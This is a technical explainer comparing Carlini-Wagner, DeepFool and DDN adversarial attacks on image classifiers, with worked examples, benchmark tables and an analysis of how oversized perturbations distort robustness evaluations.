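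Above the threshold, the exact solution for a linear classifier no longer depends on $c$. The penalty stops falling once the label changes, so going further only adds distance, and the optimum stays at the nearest boundary point. A large $c$ causes problems with gradient descent because the early steps reduce the margin as fast as possible, with almost no weight on distance. On a curved boundary, they can lead to a poor point. When Carlini and Wagner varied $c$ on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger perturbations.

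Rony and colleagues ran a full search for the best $c$ for each MNIST image. The values ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5 = 32$, a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values. This may be because the threshold in the linear formula is $2d/\|w\|_2$, where $d = m/\|w\|_2$ is the distance to the boundary, so it grows as the boundary moves away.

The attack therefore searches for $c$, and Carlini and Wagner aim for the smallest value that works. They found that this gave a result within 5% of the one from the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. In the pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), an outer loop proposes a value of $c$, an inner loop runs the whole minimisation, and the attack stores the result if it is adversarial and smaller than the best so far. Carlini's published code, *l2 attack*, is set to try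 nine values of $c$ with 10,000 iterations each, or up to 90,000 gradients per image.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* mentions fixing $c$ as a way to speed the attack up. Because the thresholds vary so much between images, a fixed value will be too small for some and too large for others.

### The DDN algorithm

DDN has no penalty weight. It keeps the perturbation at a definite length, which it adjusts by a simple rule, and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. The attack starts from the original image, $\tilde{x}_0 = x$, with a radius $\epsilon_0 = 1$. It then repeats these steps for a fixed number of iterations $K$:

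1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$ and rescale it to length α. An untargeted attack moves up the gradient of the loss for the true label. A targeted attack moves down the gradient of the loss for the target label.
2. Add this step to the current perturbation to get $\delta_k$.
3. If $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$ was adversarial, shrink the radius: $\epsilon_k = (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1}$. If it was not, enlarge it: $\epsilon_k = (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1}$.
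4. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius: $\tilde{x}_k = x + \epsilon_k\, \delta_k / \|\delta_k\|_2$. Geometrically, this projects the point onto a sphere around the original image.
5. Clip every pixel to [0, 1] and round it to one of 256 levels.

At the end, DDN returns the adversarial image with the smallest perturbation among all those it visited. The step size α starts at 1 and falls to 0.01 along half a cosine wave, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The early steps can swing the direction widely and the late ones only refine it. (Anyone reimplementing DDN should note that the printed pseudocode adds each step to the perturbation as it was before rescaling, while the paper's text and diagram start the step from the rescaled point. The description above follows the text.)

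Cross-entropy was the worst penalty in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, yet it causes no such problem here. Its gradient for the true label is

$$\nabla J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$. If the model is 99.999% sure of the true label, the other probabilities add up to 0.00001 and the gradient is tiny. Near the boundary it can be tens of thousands of times longer. Step 1 discards this length and keeps only the direction. The loss can also grow without limit, but DDN never weighs it against the size of the perturbation, and step 3 looks only at the predicted label. Rescaling does need a nonzero gradient, so a model whose gradient has rounded to exactly zero, like the distilled networks, would still be a problem.

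DDN computes the whole weighted sum in this formula with one backward pass, however many classes there are, whereas DeepFool needs a separate gradient for every class it considers.

### DDN on the curved example

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, but DDN keeps iterating. On the classifier used earlier, $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$, DeepFool started from the origin and returned a perturbation of length 0.912, although the nearest boundary point is 0.6895 away. The table shows DDN on the same problem with γ = 0.05, without rounding and with the step size fixed at 1, which is close to its value early in a 100-step run. A negative score means the label has changed.

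| Step | Radius | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (0.939, 0.470) | −0.394 |
| 2 | 0.998 | (0.758, 0.648) | −0.502 |
| 3 | 0.948 | (0.600, 0.734) | −0.505 |
| 5 | 0.855 | (0.421, 0.744) | −0.347 |
| 9 | 0.697 | (0.334, 0.612) | −0.013 |
| 10 | 0.662 | (0.326, 0.576) | +0.054 |
| 11 | 0.695 | (0.353, 0.599) | −0.010 |

DDN's first step points the same way as DeepFool's, because both follow the gradient at the origin. Later steps differ because DDN measures the gradient at points beyond the boundary, where the second pixel has more influence. The direction therefore turns towards that pixel while the radius shrinks. By step 9 the perturbation is 1% larger than the minimum. Step 10 shrinks it too far and crosses back over the boundary, so the label reverts and the radius grows again.

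The direction stops changing when the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, because adding a parallel step and rescaling leaves the direction unchanged. With two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, as the minimal one does. With many classes this holds approximately, because near the boundary between the true class and one other, the remaining classes usually have small probabilities. The perturbation may still not be minimal, since lines from the image can meet the boundary at right angles at several points, and DDN may stop at one that is not the nearest.

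### Choosing γ

Rony and colleagues derived γ from the way image files store pixels. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one pixel value by one level, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1/255. Because DDN rounds, any single-pixel change below 1.5/255 = 3/510 (and above half a level) becomes exactly one level. For DDN to be able to reach this smallest perturbation, its radius must fall below 3/510 within $K$ steps, even if it has to shrink at every one:

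$$\epsilon_0\,(1-\gamma)^K < \frac{3}{510} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma > 1 - \left(\frac{3}{510\,\epsilon_0}\right)^{1/K}.$$

With $\epsilon_0 = 1$ and $K = 100$ the right-hand side is 0.0501, and they used 0.05. (Strictly this misses by a hair, since $0.95^{100}$ is 0.00592 and 3/510 is 0.00588.)

Steps of 5% look too coarse to measure a distance accurately, but the radius shrinks and grows by slightly different amounts. One decrease followed by one increase multiplies it by

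$$(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma) = 1 - \gamma^2 = 0.9975,$$

a net reduction of 0.25%. Once the direction has settled, the radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each return to the adversarial side is 0.25% closer than the one before. Eventually the larger of the two radii also falls short of the boundary. The radius then grows twice in a row and the slow descent starts again from about 5% further out. A full cycle takes about 40 steps, and the best point in it lies within 0.25% of the boundary along that direction. So the rule for the radius costs very little accuracy, and larger errors have to come from the direction or the rounding.

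### Untargeted results

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on small undefended networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on Inception v3 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The full Carlini and Wagner attack searched over nine values of $c$, with up to 10,000 iterations for each. A short version used 100 iterations and a fixed $c$. The mean perturbation size excludes failed attacks, while the median includes them. Run times are totals for all 1,000 images on one GPU.

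| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, full | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 857 |
| | Carlini–Wagner, short | 99.4% | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
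| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, full | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| | Carlini–Wagner, short | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner, full | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| | Carlini–Wagner, short | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 | 287 |
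| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN produced perturbations that were on average 4% larger than those from the full Carlini and Wagner attack, using about one five-hundredth as many gradients. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 halved that gap. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DDN found smaller perturbations than the full Carlini and Wagner attack, so the slower attack was not finding the minimum there either. On ImageNet, DDN took ten minutes and the Carlini and Wagner attack took 35 hours.

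The figure of one five-hundredth somewhat overstates DDN's advantage. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result by 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, but they ran 10,000 "for completeness". A search over nine values of $c$ with 1,000 iterations each would need at most 9,000 gradients and would probably give results almost as good. Rony and colleagues tested nothing between 100 iterations and the full attack, so their table does not show how much computation Carlini and Wagner's method needs to match DDN.

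The comparison at 100 iterations is cleaner, and if anything it favours the Carlini and Wagner attack, because Rony and colleagues tuned that attack's learning rate and starting $c$ separately for each dataset, trying 35 combinations, but ran DDN with the same settings everywhere. DDN still had smaller mean and median perturbations on all three datasets. On ImageNet the 100-iteration Carlini and Wagner attack used about half as many gradients as DDN, because it can stop early, but its mean perturbation was more than twice as large.

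They also pooled the attacks on undefended models, keeping the smallest perturbation that Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or 1,000-step DDN found for each image. On the MNIST network, the pooled mean was 1.378. Carlini–Wagner's mean was 1.3% higher and DDN's was 3.4% higher, so neither attack found the smallest perturbation for every image. DDN had an advantage on the small CIFAR-10 network but not on a much larger one, a Wide ResNet, where the pooled mean was 0.128, Carlini–Wagner's was 0.134 and DDN's was 0.143.

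DeepFool did far worse on the Wide ResNet, with a mean of 0.509, about four times the pooled figure. At ε = 0.5, its perturbations implied a robust accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 0.1% for DDN's. An evaluator who used only DeepFool would have concluded that an undefended network was substantially robust.

### Targeted results

Targeted attacks are a harder test because the boundary with a chosen class is usually further away. Rony and colleagues targeted every wrong class for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and 100 randomly chosen classes for each ImageNet image. The table gives the mean ℓ2 norm over all targets, followed by the mean for the hardest target of each image.

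| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, full | 1.948 / 2.537 | 0.280 / 0.391 | 0.96 / 2.22 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.976 / 2.601 | 0.293 / 0.417 | 1.026 / 1.707 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.951 / 2.535 | 0.287 / 0.405 | 0.844 / 1.224 |

With 1,000 steps, DDN practically matched the full Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST and came within 4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its perturbations for the hardest targets were 45% smaller, but this comparison is less reliable because Rony and colleagues copied the Carlini and Wagner figures from the 2016 paper, which used a different sample of images and a different implementation. Rerunning the 100,000 targeted attacks at the speed of their untargeted runs would have occupied the GPU for almost five months.

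With only 100 iterations, the Carlini and Wagner attack has too few for both the minimisation and the search over $c$. When all 100 were spent on a fixed $c$, the attack reached the hardest target for 31.7% of the MNIST digits and 66.2% of the ImageNet images. Splitting them into four searches of 25 raised these rates to 69.9% and 80.6%, but left too few iterations for each minimisation. The mean perturbation size for the hardest targets rose from 2.61 to 5.01 on MNIST and from 2.30 to 8.73 on ImageNet, although part of each rise comes from including harder images. DDN with 100 steps reached the hardest target for 99.5% of the ImageNet images.

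### DeepFool's smaller median on ImageNet

The ImageNet result in the untargeted table does not fit the general pattern. DeepFool's median was 0.266 with 41 gradients per image, while DDN's was 0.319, about 20% larger, even with 1,000 steps. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, but the median includes those failures, so they cannot explain the result. Its mean was slightly larger than DDN's, which, together with the failures, suggests that it did better on the easier images and worse on the harder ones.

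Rounding may be the cause, although this is an inference from the numbers and not a finding of Rony and colleagues. They mention rounding for DDN but not for the other attacks. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. A perturbation of norm 0.266 spread evenly over all of them would change each by about 0.13 of a level, and rounding would erase it. A rounded perturbation of the same norm can change at most about 4,600 values (1.7%) by one level each.

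Rounding to whole pixel levels can greatly increase the minimum norm. For example, suppose a linear classifier weights 100 pixels equally, and reaching the boundary requires changes that add up to 10 levels. Without rounding, the best perturbation changes every pixel by 0.1 levels and has a norm of 1 level. With rounding, it changes ten pixels by one level each and has a norm of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ levels. The increase is smaller when some pixels matter much more than others, as they do in real networks.

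The other datasets fit this explanation. Spread evenly over the image, DDN's median perturbation would be about 13 levels per pixel on MNIST and about 0.6 of a level on CIFAR-10, so rounding should matter much less, and DDN beat DeepFool on both. DDN's median on ImageNet also hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 steps, which suggests that a lack of iterations does not explain its result there. Carlini and Wagner had already warned that their perturbations were small enough for rounding to matter. They rounded their images at the end and, where this undid the attack, changed one pixel at a time to restore it. *Walking on the Edge* (2019), which introduces another fast attack, also calls quantisation a major issue in this literature.

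Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because the full Carlini and Wagner attack, apparently without any rounding, had a median of 0.398 on the same images, worse than DDN's. DDN's starting radius of 1, almost four times DeepFool's median, may also contribute. DDN chooses its first directions from gradients measured at that distance, and those directions may lead towards a class whose boundary is not the nearest. Running DDN with and without rounding, and from a smaller radius, would separate the two effects.

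The ImageNet figures also conflict with the ones at the start of this section. Both teams attacked Inception v3, but Carlini and Wagner found DeepFool's mean perturbation almost three times as large as their own attack's, while Rony and colleagues found it 19% smaller. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues used the one in Foolbox, a public library, and translated the Carlini and Wagner attack from one programming framework to another. Differences in implementation most likely explain the reversed ranking. *Adversarial Library*, a software package, now provides all three attacks, which makes it easier to compare them under the same conditions.

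### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

DDN also had a less direct test outside its developers' own experiments. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which attacks had to find small ℓ2 perturbations of 64 × 64 images. The attacks had access only to the label that a model returned, not its logits or gradients, and could submit at most 1,000 inputs per image. The score was the median perturbation size against the five strongest defences, with failures included. Rony and Hafemann, two of DDN's developers, came first among 96 participants in the untargeted track and third among 63 in the targeted track.

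DDN needs gradients, so it could not attack the competing models directly. Rony and Hafemann ran it on 11 networks of their own, along with a single-step gradient attack, and kept only the directions of the resulting perturbations. For each direction, they increased the length until the competing model changed its label, then refined the length by binary search. They then improved the best result with the boundary attack, which makes small random moves along the decision boundary and needs only labels. The approach relies on the fact that adversarial perturbations for one network often work on another, and Rony and Hafemann found that directions from adversarially trained networks transferred better. In the targeted track, this approach often found no adversarial image, so the attack returned a training picture of the target class.

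The win shows that DDN can supply useful directions, but it is little evidence of how close DDN comes to the minimum perturbation when it can compute the model's gradients. Brendel and colleagues do not separate DDN's contribution from those of the single-step attack, the choice of networks and the final refinement. The team that won the targeted track used DeepFool in a similar role.

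## Why fast attacks return perturbations that are too large

On the Wide ResNet that Rony and colleagues attacked, DeepFool's mean perturbation was four times the smallest mean that any of their attacks achieved, and DDN's was 12% above that minimum. Two conditions help explain such errors. Every minimal ℓ2 perturbation satisfies them if the decision boundary is smooth near the closest point and no pixel there has hit its limit of 0 or 1.

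- The perturbation ends on the decision boundary. If it went further, a shorter multiple of it would already reach the boundary.
- The perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary where it ends. If it leaned to one side, sliding its end point along the boundary towards the other side would shorten it.

Let $g$ be the original class's logit minus the new class's logit. The two conditions are then

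$$g(x+\delta^*) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta^* = -\lambda\, \nabla g(x+\delta^*) \ \text{ for some } \lambda > 0 .$$

The assumption about pixels matters because a black pixel cannot get darker. When following the gradient would darken a black pixel, the best valid perturbation leaves it unchanged and is therefore not parallel to the gradient. This is common on MNIST, where most of each image is black.

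An attack can return too large a perturbation because it overshoots the boundary or because it moves in the wrong direction. A line search corrects the overshoot but not the direction. It repeatedly halves the interval between the original image and the adversarial one, and needs only ten forward passes to locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the perturbation's length.

### Splitting the error in the worked example

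For the classifier $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$ and an input at the origin, DeepFool stepped to (0.8, 0.4), where the score was −0.16. Every point in that direction has the form $(2s, s)$, so a line search solves

$$1 - 2.5s - s^2 = 0, \qquad s \approx 0.351,$$

and ends at (0.702, 0.351). The nearest boundary point is (0.352, 0.593).

| Perturbation | Length | Excess over the next row |
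|---|---|---|
| DeepFool's output, with the extra 2% | 0.912 | 0.018 |
| DeepFool's step | 0.894 | 0.110 |
| After a line search | 0.784 | 0.095 |
| True minimum | 0.690 | – |

In this example, overshooting adds slightly more to the perturbation's size than moving in the wrong direction does. The proportions depend on how the function curves. In the flipped-sign example, where DeepFool's steps approached the boundary without crossing it, almost all of the difference between 1.013 and 0.959 came from the wrong direction.

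DeepFool moved in the wrong direction because it measured the gradient only at the origin, where the term $-x_2^2$ has no slope. The perturbation points along (1, 0.5), but the boundary's normal at the line-searched point is along (1, 1.20), 24 degrees away. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) also blame the linear approximation when DeepFool's result is far from optimal.

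The cosine also shows roughly how much shorter the perturbation could be in a better direction. If the boundary were flat, its distance from the original image would be the perturbation's length times the cosine, or 0.784 × 0.916 = 0.718. The true minimum is slightly smaller because this boundary curves back towards the origin.

### DeepFool's errors on real networks

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked both conditions on CIFAR-10. To test for overshooting, they scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 images on a ResNet-18 and recorded how many still changed the label. Perturbations that ended on the boundary would stop working once the scale dropped below 1, or below 0.98 allowing for the extra 2% that DeepFool adds deliberately. The number that still worked fell sharply only near 0.9.

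They also added a line search to DeepFool and five other attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows median ℓ2 norms, and its last column gives the smallest median of the six attacks.

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | Smallest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WRN-28-10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained with DDN | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Second adversarially trained network | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
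| Third adversarially trained network | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

On the standard network, the line search removed 0.03 of a known excess of 0.10. Most of the rest presumably comes from the perturbation's direction. On the third adversarially trained network, overshooting accounted for more than two thirds of the excess. These splits are approximate because they compare medians and the last column is only an upper bound. The DeepFool figure also varies between comparisons. In another one, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median of 0.26 for a standard WRN-28-10.

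The cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient where it ended measures how closely their directions match. It averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees, which is still far from random, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. SuperDeepFool, which adds a step to correct the direction, reached 0.72 and 0.80 on the two larger networks.

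These average cosines are a poor guide to how much too long the perturbations are. On a flat boundary, a cosine of 0.21 would make a line-searched perturbation almost five times too long, but the known excess on the standard WRN-28-10 is a factor of 1.8 (0.16 against 0.09). One reason may be that DeepFool's end point usually lies beyond the boundary, where the gradient can differ from the boundary's normal. But the researchers also measured the angle at the boundary itself, after a line search on ResNet-18, and the cosines were not concentrated near 1 there either, so the direction really is wrong.

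The gradient's direction should be more accurate for images close to the boundary, because it has less distance over which to change. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a theorem that makes this precise for smooth functions. For any angle, however small, the gradient at an image lies within that angle of the normal at the nearest boundary point if the image is close enough to the boundary. An evaluator cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular image is close enough.

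### When both conditions hold and the perturbation is still too large

A perturbation can pass both tests without being minimal. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - 2x_2^2$, again with the input at the origin. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so DeepFool steps to (1, 0). The score at (1, 0) is exactly zero and the gradient is again (−1, 0), so the perturbation ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it. The extra 2% then changes the label. But the boundary point (0.25, 0.612) is only 0.661 from the origin, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 50% too long.

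To see what went wrong, move along the boundary to the point with $x_2 = t$. Its squared distance from the origin is

$$(1 - 2t^2)^2 + t^2 = 1 - 3t^2 + 4t^4 .$$

For small $t$ this is less than 1, so (1, 0) is a local maximum of the distance and sliding either way shortens the perturbation. More generally, suppose a perturbation of length $R$ meets the boundary at a right angle, and the boundary curves towards the original image with curvature $\kappa$ at that point. Sliding a small distance $t$ along the boundary changes the squared length by about $(1 - \kappa R)\,t^2$. The point is a local minimum if $\kappa R < 1$, meaning the boundary bends less than a sphere of radius $R$ around the image. In the example, $\kappa R = 4$. With many pixels, $\kappa R$ must be less than 1 in every direction in which the end point could slide. Zhang and colleagues assume the same kind of limit on bending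 in the convergence proof for their attack.

DDN has the same problem if it starts exactly at the origin. The gradient has no $x_2$ component anywhere on the $x_1$ axis, so every step stays on the axis and the attack settles near distance 1 however long it runs. But starting at (0, 0.01) is enough to make it move away from the axis. With a step size of 1, the ratio of $x_2$ to $x_1$ is 0.05 after one step, 0.13 after two and 0.31 after three, and it keeps growing towards 2.45, its value at the nearest boundary point.

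### Local optima and random restarts

A true local minimum is harder to escape, since every small move along the boundary makes the perturbation longer. Even a linear classifier can have several. Suppose the input is at the origin in class A, and the logits of B and C relative to A are

$$f_B - f_A = 2(x_1 - 1), \qquad f_C - f_A = 10(x_2 - 0.7).$$

The boundary with B is at distance 1 and the boundary with C is at 0.7. DeepFool compares the two distances and correctly moves towards C. DDN follows the cross-entropy gradient, which weights each class by its probability. At the origin, B's logit is 2 below A's and C's is 7 below, so B is about 150 times as probable as C and the gradient points almost entirely towards B. DDN settles near (1, 0), so its perturbation is 43% longer than necessary. More iterations only bring it closer to that point.

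A random restart runs the attack again from a slightly altered image, and the evaluator keeps the smallest perturbation. If each run has probability $p$ of reaching the nearest boundary point, then $n$ independent runs find it with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, ten runs succeed 65% of the time and 44 runs succeed 99% of the time. With $p = 0.001$, ten runs succeed 1% of the time.

In the three-class example, DDN reaches the boundary with C from a start at (0, 0.3) but not from (0, 0.2). In two dimensions, a random perturbation can easily move the start by 0.3 in a particular direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector of length $L$ has a component of only about $L/55$ in any given direction, so it would typically need a length of 17 to move the image that far. Random restarts can therefore move an attack off an unstable point, like (1, 0) in the earlier example, or out of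 a small flat region, but they may rarely lead it to a distant part of the boundary.

In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on one MNIST image from about 400 random starting points. The ℓ2 norms clustered between 1.41 and 1.47, a spread of only about 4%. They then did the same with Sign-OPT, an attack that sees only the predicted label and moves along the boundary, and got norms from 1.36 to 1.55. Since Sign-OPT found a smaller perturbation, most Carlini and Wagner runs had agreed closely on a norm that was not minimal. This is one image on one network, but it illustrates why agreement between restarts is weak evidence of a true minimum.

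Targeted runs offer a more systematic way to vary the search. Scionis and colleagues aimed attacks at each of the nine most probable wrong classes in turn, while accepting any misclassification they met on the way. They then let an algorithm choose how to divide a fixed number of queries between attacks. Its largest ℓ2 combination, with 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, spent 4,000 on restarts and 4,700 on targeted runs. DDN was among the available attacks but received none. (Their version of DDN did not support random restarts.)

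This extra searching helped only modestly. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on the 13 models not used to choose the combination of attacks. Seven eighths of the added queries went to restarts and targeted runs. The 4,000-query version already included four attacks and some restarts, so extra searching could improve a single run of a single attack by more.

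### DDN errors that more iterations reduce

DDN rarely overshoots by much, because it keeps shrinking the radius after it has found an adversarial image. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to DDN, the median perturbation size did not fall by more than 0.01 on any of the four networks in the table above. DDN's larger errors come from moving in a poor direction or running out of steps.

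The radius can shrink only so fast. It starts at 1, grows to 1.05 on the first step because the original image is not adversarial, and then falls by at most 5% per step. After 20 steps it cannot be below

$$1.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.396,$$

which is larger than DDN's median perturbation of about 0.32 on Inception v3. Reaching 0.132, its median on the small CIFAR-10 network, takes at least 42 steps even if every image along the way is adversarial. A run of 100 steps then has 58 left in which to refine the direction.

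The direction of the perturbation also takes time to settle. Early in the run the step has length 1, so at a radius of 0.3 the latest gradient has more than three times the weight of the existing perturbation. If the gradients are noisy, the direction then changes a lot from one step to the next. By the end the step has length 0.01 and each gradient has a weight of about 3%, which averages the noise over roughly the last 30 steps. A longer run has more steps in this final phase and averages over more of them.

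More iterations help most when the decision boundary is far from the input. In the targeted ImageNet attacks by Rony and colleagues, going from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced the mean perturbation for the hardest target by 28%, and 300 steps were enough for most of that reduction. In the untargeted attacks, the median perturbation fell by only about 1%.

### DDN errors that remain

That small improvement still leaves DDN above the minimum. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation size of 0.17 for DDN after 1,000 steps, while four other attacks achieved 0.09 or 0.10. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, DDN's median was 1.10 and the lowest median was 0.80. Rounding to whole pixel levels may explain part of the gap. Extra iterations would not remove its effect, or those of several other causes.

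DDN's preset starting radius can be too large. On the standard ResNet-50, a starting radius of 1 is about ten times the distance to the nearest boundary, so the early gradients may lead DDN towards a more distant one, as on Inception v3. A longer run may not help, because it starts from the same radius and can head towards the same distant boundary. Pintor and colleagues list the preset radius among DDN's weaknesses.

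**Saturated cross-entropy.** DDN's rescaling copes with a tiny gradient, but rounding can corrupt the direction before the gradient vanishes. The cross-entropy gradient can be split into two parts,

$$\nabla J = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla f_k ,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the true logit leads by about 17. The first part then disappears while the second survives, so the attack raises the wrong classes' logits without trying to lower the true one. At a lead of about 104, the other probabilities round to zero as well, which leaves no gradient to rescale, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. Pintor and colleagues use the difference between logits instead, which is less prone to saturation.

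**Flat or misleading gradients.** Averaging helps only when the noise differs from step to step. Some defences, intentionally or not, make a network's gradients consistently uninformative, and an attack that follows those gradients will go wrong however long it runs. Scionis and colleagues warn that none of the gradient-based attacks in their pool faithfully evaluates such defences. Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem is most likely to occur close to the original images and away from the boundary, and they use random starts to avoid it.

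On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that 1,000 steps of DDN produced no adversarial image for 0.7% of the inputs. DDN probably moved in the wrong direction rather than running out of steps, because a radius growing by 5% per step would reach 28, the greatest possible distance between two MNIST images, within 69 steps. On the same network, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on under 5% of the images despite using 90,000 gradients on each, and DeepFool's median perturbation was 5.31, compared with 1.26 for the best attack.

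DDN can return perturbations that are too large because it rescales each one to a chosen radius after every step, even if the step had found a shorter one that worked. Suppose the model misclassifies points along some direction only at distances between 0.4 and 0.7, and DDN is at distance 1, where the label is still correct. The gradient may point back towards the misclassified region. A step of 0.4 would then land inside it, at 0.6, but DDN rescales the perturbation to 1.05 and never tests that point. Pintor and colleagues consider the rescaling a more serious problem in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels, because it stops the attack from exploring nearby points and finding a useful direction.

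## How an oversized perturbation inflates a robustness score

Papers usually report a model's robust accuracy at a single ε. An oversized perturbation inflates that number only if ε lies between the image's true distance from the boundary and the distance the attack returned. Suppose the true distance is 0.8 and the attack returns 1.2. With either distance, the image counts as robust at ε = 0.5 and broken at ε = 1.5. At ε = 1.0 it should count as broken, but with the attack's distance it counts as robust.

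Over a whole test set, the error in robust accuracy is the share of images for which this happens:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) - \rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\,[\,\|\delta^*(x)\|_p \le \varepsilon < d(x)\,]$$

Suppose ten images have true distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and an attack's perturbations are all 50% too large.

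| ε | True robust accuracy | Robust accuracy from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 10% |

The attack stretches the robustness curve to the right, so the robust accuracy measured at any ε is the true robust accuracy at ε/1.5. The size of the error depends on how many images have true distances between ε/1.5 and ε. Three images have true distances between 0.67 and 1.0, so the score at ε = 1.0 doubles. Only one lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the score at ε = 0.5 rises by ten points.

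A second model, with distances 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7, is more robust than the first at every rank, from the easiest image to the hardest. If the attack is exact on this model, it gives a robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 1.0, and the first model appears more robust with 60%. If the attack's perturbations were 50% too large on both models, the second would score 70% against the first's 60%, and the order would be right. A large error that affects all models alike can leave their ranking correct, at least where their true robust accuracy curves do not cross.

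### Three models under three attacks

Rony and colleagues found such a reversal on real networks. For each of two datasets, they compared an undefended model, a model that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained with PGD, and a model they had trained themselves on DDN perturbations. They attacked each model with DeepFool, the full Carlini and Wagner attack and 1,000 steps of DDN, then kept the smallest perturbation for each image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

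| Dataset and ℓ2 limit | Model | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1.5 | Undefended | 81.8 | 42.1 | 45.2 | 40.8 |
| | PGD-trained | 93.1 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| | DDN-trained | 92.7 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | Undefended | 38.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | PGD-trained | 64.7 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| | DDN-trained | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

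Measured with DeepFool alone, the PGD-trained MNIST model appears slightly more robust than the DDN-trained one, with 93.1% accuracy against 92.7%. Under the best of three attacks, it is about 20 points behind, at 67.3% against 87.2%. DeepFool's 0.4-point gap is only four images in 1,000, but its median perturbation sizes show a clearer lead for the PGD-trained model, 5.29 against 4.18. The best-of-three medians reverse that order, at 1.83 for the PGD-trained model and 2.55 for the DDN-trained one.

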